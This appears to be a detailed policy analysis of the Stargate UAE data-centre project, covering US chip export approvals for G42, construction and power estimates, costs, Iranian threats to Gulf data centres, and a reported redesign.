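On 2 November 2025 CBS broadcast an interview in which President Trump said the United States would let nobody else have Nvidia's most advanced chips. On 19 November his administration approved them for G42. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". G42 could therefore presumably choose other models with the same total computing power.

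The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not list them, but wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests some details were still undecided.

Most public information about the safeguards comes from G42. The company said that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and that the framework had approval under Commerce Department guidelines. On its website, G42 describes controls on physical and remote access, staff screening, continuous monitoring, and separation of the regulated machines from other systems. It also intends to track the use of computing power cryptographically. These measures address the main routes for diversion, but G42's description is too general to show how well they would work. An access log, for example, protects against a front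 company only if someone checks who is behind the account.

Another safeguard, a "common operating picture", was less advanced than G42 implied. In November G42 wrote that the licensing built on one developed by the two countries, but in April 2026 the US State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" one, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational.

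The public does not know which customers the conditions exclude, whether American inspectors can enter the buildings, or what happens after a breach. The delivery schedule was not public either, and in January 2026 Soliman warned that a delay between approval and delivery would be damaging because chips become outdated quickly. A first shipment reached the UAE only in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

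### How much of the first phase 35,000 chips would fill

The approval can be converted into megawatts using Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. One GB300-generation processor performs about 5 × 10¹⁵, or about 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the first phase's 253,000 H100-equivalents equal 100,000 processors. Dividing 200 megawatts among them gives 2 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the rest of the server and the network.

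The difficulty is what a "GB300" is. Nvidia uses the name for a module that contains two AI processors, but people in the industry often use such names for a single processor. The choice doubles the result:

| Meaning of one "GB300" | Processors | H100-equivalents | IT power | Share of first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 35,000 | about 89,000 | 70 MW | 35% |
| A module with two processors | 70,000 | about 177,000 | 140 MW | 70% |

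The lower figure is more likely. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single processors when they give such numbers for the GB200, the previous model. Soliman must have been counting single processors too when he compared the 35,000 chips with 500,000 for a gigawatt, since his figure also works out at 2 kilowatts a chip.

The shares would rise if the partners' 200 megawatts included cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre like this one needs up to 1.4 times its IT power in total, which would leave about 143 megawatts for the computers. G42's chips would then fill about half of the first phase on the lower count and nearly all of it on the higher one.

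All of this assumes that G42 would put every chip into Stargate UAE, but the department approved sales to G42 as a company without mentioning the site, so G42 might use some elsewhere. If the more likely count is right, the first phase needed Oracle's licences or a second approval for G42 before it could run at full capacity.

### Construction

Construction moved faster than licensing. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 9 June 2025, eighteen days after the announcement. On 16 October G42 told The National that structural work on the first 200 megawatts was well advanced, that the first mechanical systems had arrived, and that it had bought all the equipment with long delivery times. In a data centre this usually includes transformers, generators and cooling machinery, and shortages of these delay many projects.

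Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said the company would build "the first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months, which would mean finishing between April and October 2027. On the same day, G42 promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026, so Al Naqbi may have meant a larger part of the project. He expected the whole gigawatt within three years, or by October 2028.

Epoch AI found two partly built halls in a satellite image from 16 November 2025, and no clear evidence that work had started on any others, which supports G42's account of the first phase. On 5 December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala said that the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The National reported that more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, but these figures give little indication of how much work remained.

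Epoch AI expected the two halls to start operating slightly later, in December 2026. It reached that date by comparing them with Khazna's data centre in Ajman, which was running more than a year late and was also due that month. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi halls looked three to six months behind Ajman but were going up faster. The comparison is reasonable because Khazna was building both, though the Ajman delay shows how far the company's schedules can slip.

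### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements. Where it can see the cooling equipment, it counts the units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the computers inside. It then infers which chips are likely to be there and how many. By its own analysis, 80% of its estimates of the computers' power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

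The type of cooling at Stargate UAE is listed as unknown, so the 200-megawatt figure probably comes from the partners' announcement. The image confirms only that two large buildings existed.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach its full gigawatt in January 2028. The first two halls were on course to take about a year and a half. If eight more 100-megawatt halls had all started in December 2025 and taken as long, the site could have reached 1 gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027, but Epoch AI thought it more realistic that the starts would be several months apart.

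The outside estimate is nine months earlier than G42's three-year target, but Epoch AI had no evidence that work had started on any of the eight halls. At the same building speed, G42 could start all eight as late as April 2027 and still meet its target.

### Cost and area

The $30 billion figure was public by January 2026, when the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the campus would cost more than that to build. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) described the project as 5 gigawatts, and in June Fortune also applied the figure to the entire campus. Applying it to all 5 gigawatts is almost certainly wrong if it includes chips. Epoch AI uses a standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would cost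 $190 billion, or $60 billion without any computers.

A cost of $30 billion for Stargate UAE's one gigawatt is plausible and may be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt when the gigawatt includes cooling and other overhead, so the two figures may differ only in what they count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI also applies the same rate everywhere, which means its estimate does not reflect Emirati wages, land prices or any discount the partners negotiated.

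Cabral reported that the cost had risen by half from a spring 2025 forecast of about $20 billion. The increase may not be real, because Axios' source had used $20 billion for the investments in both countries together. If that was the earlier forecast, the two figures cover different investments.

There are two figures for the area of the 5-gigawatt campus, 26 and 19.2 square kilometres, and nobody has officially explained the difference. Mr Al Naqbi used the larger figure, as the U.S. Department of Commerce had, and included land for community, industrial, research and logistics uses. The smaller figure may leave some of this land out. Stargate UAE would occupy only part of the campus.

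### Power supply

Abu Dhabi had begun to plan electricity for AI before Stargate UAE was announced. In April 2025 two state-controlled utilities, Taqa and Ewec, confirmed a $9.8 billion programme, according to MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025). It combined 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra and new grid connections. The solar project is meant to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night. The panels have to produce far more than that by day to charge the batteries, which could supply 1 gigawatt for 19 hours when full.

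The gas plant is meant to support the solar project. Its open-cycle design lets it start quickly but wastes more fuel than a design that also uses the exhaust heat. Rahman (2025), in *Taqa and Ewec complete $980 million Al Dhafra power plant deal*, reported that the financing was complete by 30 December, with 85% of it borrowed. The lenders included two Chinese state banks, ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China did not affect other business such as these loans, which give the banks no access to chips.

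According to the energy newsletter MEES, both the solar project and the gas plant were due in 2027, so the first phase of Stargate UAE would have to start on power from existing plants. This should be manageable, since even with full overhead the first phase would need 280 megawatts, about 1.4% of the country's average demand.

The full campus would be much harder to supply. It would use the equivalent of a quarter of current UAE electricity demand, according to an October 2026 estimate in Zanon. Five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh). National demand is 173 TWh, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. If the 5 gigawatts counted only IT power, the share could reach about a third.

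A March 2026 forecast by Wood Mackenzie implies that Stargate UAE will not be running at its full gigawatt by 2030, about two years after the completion dates given by G42 and Epoch AI. Wood Mackenzie estimated that all the data centres in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025 and would use just over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use almost 9 TWh a year at full power.

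## War, redesign and delivery, March to December 2026

### Attacks on Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

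In April Iran's armed forces published a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site, with a caption claiming that Iran could see everything. Two of Reuters' sources said the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, which hosts US troops and was attacked during the war. Reuters wrote that the location had not been publicly known. But secrecy could not have protected the site for long, because its buildings are large enough for satellites to photograph, and one had done so in November 2025.

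The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but it collapsed within days, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran announced that it had aimed missiles at them. Bloomberg described the images in a September report, which appeared in Arabic as Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

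### Wider access to chips from July 2026

The war endangered the site but also helped the UAE get chips for it. On 10 July the US Commerce Department loosened its export controls on the country, partly in recognition of Emirati support for "Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitment to preventing diversion.

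Until then G42 had needed a licence for its chips, and its approval of November 2025 covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The new rule replaced such approvals with a list of organisations that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces.
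- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The builder of Stargate UAE and both of its operators are therefore on the list, and the rule does not cap the number of chips. The chips G42 was previously allowed would probably have used only about a third of the first 200 megawatts. Since July, the practical limits have been how many chips Nvidia can deliver and how many the partners can pay for and protect.

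The rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced chips to the UAE, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis. A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Emirati state-owned corporations and government contractors are not covered by the government's approval. MGX also still needs licences, although the bureau promised to "favorably review" applications involving it.

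This test works better against physical diversion than against remote misuse, because a customer who rents computing power through a front company never receives a chip. Other export rules on forbidden users and uses still apply, but enforcing them depends on how well G42, OpenAI and Oracle check their customers.

G42's access is also temporary and expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. To keep it, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply for a new approval. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. It could mean registering a parent company in Delaware, which would be easy, or selling control to Americans, which would take G42 away from the UAE's national security adviser.

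The date matters because most of the chips for the other 800 megawatts would probably arrive after it. The eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date, so Oracle or OpenAI could import the chips if G42 lost its approval. That would also strengthen the American partners' position in any dispute over who controls the machines.

The bureau wrote that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, but gave no amounts. Washington had previously tied the timing of licences to Emirati investment plans. By approving G42 in advance, it gave up much of this leverage until the April deadline and removed a point at which officials could object. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quoted a former Commerce Department official as saying that there would no longer be room for debate inside the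 administration about licences for companies like G42.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade, although its company Humain had received the same chip allowance as G42 in November 2025. The UAE's role in the war is one possible reason for the difference, and the one the department emphasised.

### The reported redesign

By September Emirati officials were reconsidering where to put the rest of the campus. Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was "quietly revising" its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, citing six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions. The review had begun soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours.

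Not all six sources supported every detail:

| What the sources told Reuters | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The UAE is revising its plans for the campus | Six |
| The campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country | Four |
| The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming | Three |
| The first phase will continue, with some protection against air attack | Two |
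| Officials are considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data | Two |
| Blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling are likely | One |

Officials were also considering putting some of the other facilities underground. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but it has mountains in the northern and north-eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security and resilience standards expected of critical infrastructure. This leaves room for a redesign, since construction of the first buildings can proceed as planned while officials revise the later ones. OpenAI said only that it was making good progress on infrastructure and adoption. The Emirati technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond.

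Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect costs and completion dates. Its report is good evidence that a serious review was under way, because the sources came from several governments and companies, but it is weaker evidence for any particular design.

It is also unclear how much of Stargate UAE would stay at its current site. Reuters used "first phase" for the whole 1-gigawatt cluster, so on that reading only the other 4 gigawatts would move. But the two sources who expected the first phase to continue may have meant the 200 megawatts already under construction. In that case, the remaining 800 megawatts could move too.

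### What dispersal and hardening would change

The main technical reason to put a gigawatt of chips in one place is to train large models. Training splits the data among thousands of processors that repeatedly combine their results, so a slow connection holds up all of them. A signal takes half a microsecond to cross 100 metres of optical fibre inside a hall. It would take at least a millisecond, or 2,000 times as long, to travel the roughly 200 kilometres from the Abu Dhabi site to the mountains of Fujairah.

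The amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. If two sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange a 2-byte update for each weight, the updates total 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to send over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. Engineers can lay more fibre, compress the updates or exchange them less often, but these options add cost or can make training less efficient.

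Dispersal would do much less harm to inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request needs servers at only one site, and a user would not notice an extra millisecond of delay. The two governments had promoted the campus largely as a way to serve people within 3,200 kilometres, which several sites could do almost as well as one.

Each of five 1-gigawatt sites could host training runs on the scale planned for Stargate UAE. If the same capacity were split among fifty 100-megawatt sites, a company would have to connect many of them for its largest runs.

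Each additional site also needs its own grid connection, backup generators, cooling plant and guards. Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt includes $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. If dispersal and hardening raised that $12 billion by, say, a quarter, a gigawatt would cost $3 billion more, or about 8%. Computers make up so much of the total that even expensive buildings need not make the project unaffordable. More fibre, air defences and higher insurance premiums would add to the cost.

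Putting a data centre underground protects the chips more than it protects the service. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a buried 100-megawatt hall must send about 100 megawatts of heat to the surface. The cooling equipment that releases this heat remains exposed, as do most power lines. An attacker who destroyed the cooling could shut down the hall without damaging the chips directly. Backup power and cooling may therefore do as much as thicker concrete to keep the service running.

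Losing one small site would matter less than losing part of a large campus, but spreading the sites out would require more air-defence batteries, because each covers a limited area. Jamming helps mainly against drones that depend on radio or satellite navigation, and does little against a ballistic missile that steers by its own instruments.

New locations would probably delay the later gigawatts, because builders would have to survey, excavate and connect each site to the grid. Work could go faster if several sites already had spare power. The two halls of the first phase were already partly built in November 2025, so they could not be moved underground, but G42 could still add walls, defences and spare equipment around them. If the remaining 800 megawatts are also under review, the time to decide is short, because G42 would have to start the last halls by about April 2027 to meet its target.

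### Renewed threats in October and November

Iran returned to the subject in October, as negotiations stalled. According to Fortune, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that renewed heavy fighting could bring attacks on the Gulf's data centres, AI sites and cables. The threat to cables matters for the dispersal plan because a network of smaller sites depends more on the links between them.

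Rezaei went further in a CNN interview in late November, saying that attacks on the data centres American companies were building in the region could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", worse than the crash of 1929. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, found no evidence for this prediction, and noted that Gulf states had shown they could intercept attacks and that the United States should have about half of the world's data-centre market by 2030.

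These are good reasons to doubt that Iran could wreck the American economy by attacking the Gulf, but they are less reassuring for the owners of a single site. Iran had already damaged Amazon's data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE puts $7.6 billion of buildings and equipment in two halls.

Even without another attack, the threats could do harm by making customers or insurers hesitate. Winston Ma, an investor and professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds could provide buildings and electricity, but that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects risked becoming high-tech real estate without servers. Khazna said in the same report that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence. An adviser to data-centre operators in the region said some international investors were carrying on much as before,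 while others preferred to wait.

### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

The first phase was probably not in full operation by 5 December 2026. Mubadala's chief executive had promised it for the third quarter, but by early September Khazna was planning to start it in the fourth. EconoTimes reported in late October that G42 still expected it to begin operating in 2026 but had given no specific date. None of the partners appears to have announced a start since then.

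Epoch AI still listed the site at 0 megawatts in November, but its satellite image was a year old and could not show whether Khazna had since finished the halls. Its December start date is only a forecast, so if its page now lists 200 megawatts without a newer image or a company statement, that will not prove the site is running.

The lack of an announcement is more informative, though not conclusive. The partners would normally want to publicise the opening of their first Stargate site outside the United States, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November to sign other agreements. But Iran had named the site as a target, which is a reason to keep quiet. Bloomberg also reported that the campus was said to have dropped the name "Stargate" for its first phase, so an opening might be announced under another name.

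Part of the site could already be working. The first chips reached the UAE in May, and Khazna could bring one hall or a few rows of machines into service before the rest. A new satellite image could show whether the halls and their cooling equipment are complete, but only a statement from the companies or evidence of power use could establish how many chips are in use.

The war may have contributed to the delay. Bloomberg's sources said the companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, and Reuters' sources expected changes to the site. But Epoch AI's forecast of December does not rely on the war, and ordinary construction delays could explain a slip of one quarter.

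### The Abu Dhabi agreements of 2 November

OpenAI made deals with the Emirati state without waiting for the site. On 2 November Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, met Mr Altman and watched the signing of four agreements. Two were for the project to check applications against government rules and the five-year deal with Inception42. The other two, to which Inception42 is also a party, were with large state companies. ADNOC, the national oil company, will use OpenAI's models in its operations and its investment and commercial decisions. Mubadala will use them to find and analyse investments and assess their risks.

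The government's rule-checking project has the most detailed safeguards. According to Stanciuc, each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decisions. These safeguards will protect applicants more if officials examine the reasoning rather than simply accept the result, and if applicants can see that reasoning. The announcement did not cover either point.

The project uses OpenAI's "UAE inference residency", as the state news agency called it in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The models answer requests on chips inside the country, so the government's data need not go abroad for processing. ADNOC's agreement also relies on computing inside the UAE.

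The service does not show that Stargate UAE is running, because the agency did not name the data centres and any suitable site in the country could host it. A pilot for food imports also needs very little power. Even a thousand of Nvidia's newest processors, at about 2 kilowatts each, would use 2 megawatts, or 1% of the first phase's capacity.

Under the July rule, the government's approval does not allow ADNOC, a state-owned corporation, to receive advanced chips without a licence. ADNOC can still use OpenAI's models on chips that an approved company controls.

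### Stargate UK and later partnerships

OpenAI used the Stargate name for a much smaller project in Britain. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (September 2025) named Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, as its partners. OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 AI processors in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential for 31,000 over time. At 2 kilowatts each, 8,000 processors would need about 16 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 62, less than a third of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase.

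OpenAI presented the British capacity as a way to run its models under local jurisdiction for public services, research, national security and regulated industries such as finance, whereas in Abu Dhabi it planned a cluster large enough to serve customers far beyond the UAE. The British plan included no matching investment in American data centres and spread the capacity over several sites from the start, including Cobalt Park in north-east England.

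The British plan was closer to the original idea of OpenAI for Countries, which was to give a country computing on its own soil for its own needs. The Abu Dhabi project combines that with an export business, a foreign-investment deal and a test of American chip policy. The Malta partnership, announced in May 2026, instead offered citizens ChatGPT Plus and a course on AI.

Al-Eqtisadiah reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had scaled back its plans for other international Stargate sites and dropped the Stargate name from its newer projects. The newspaper did not identify the sites.
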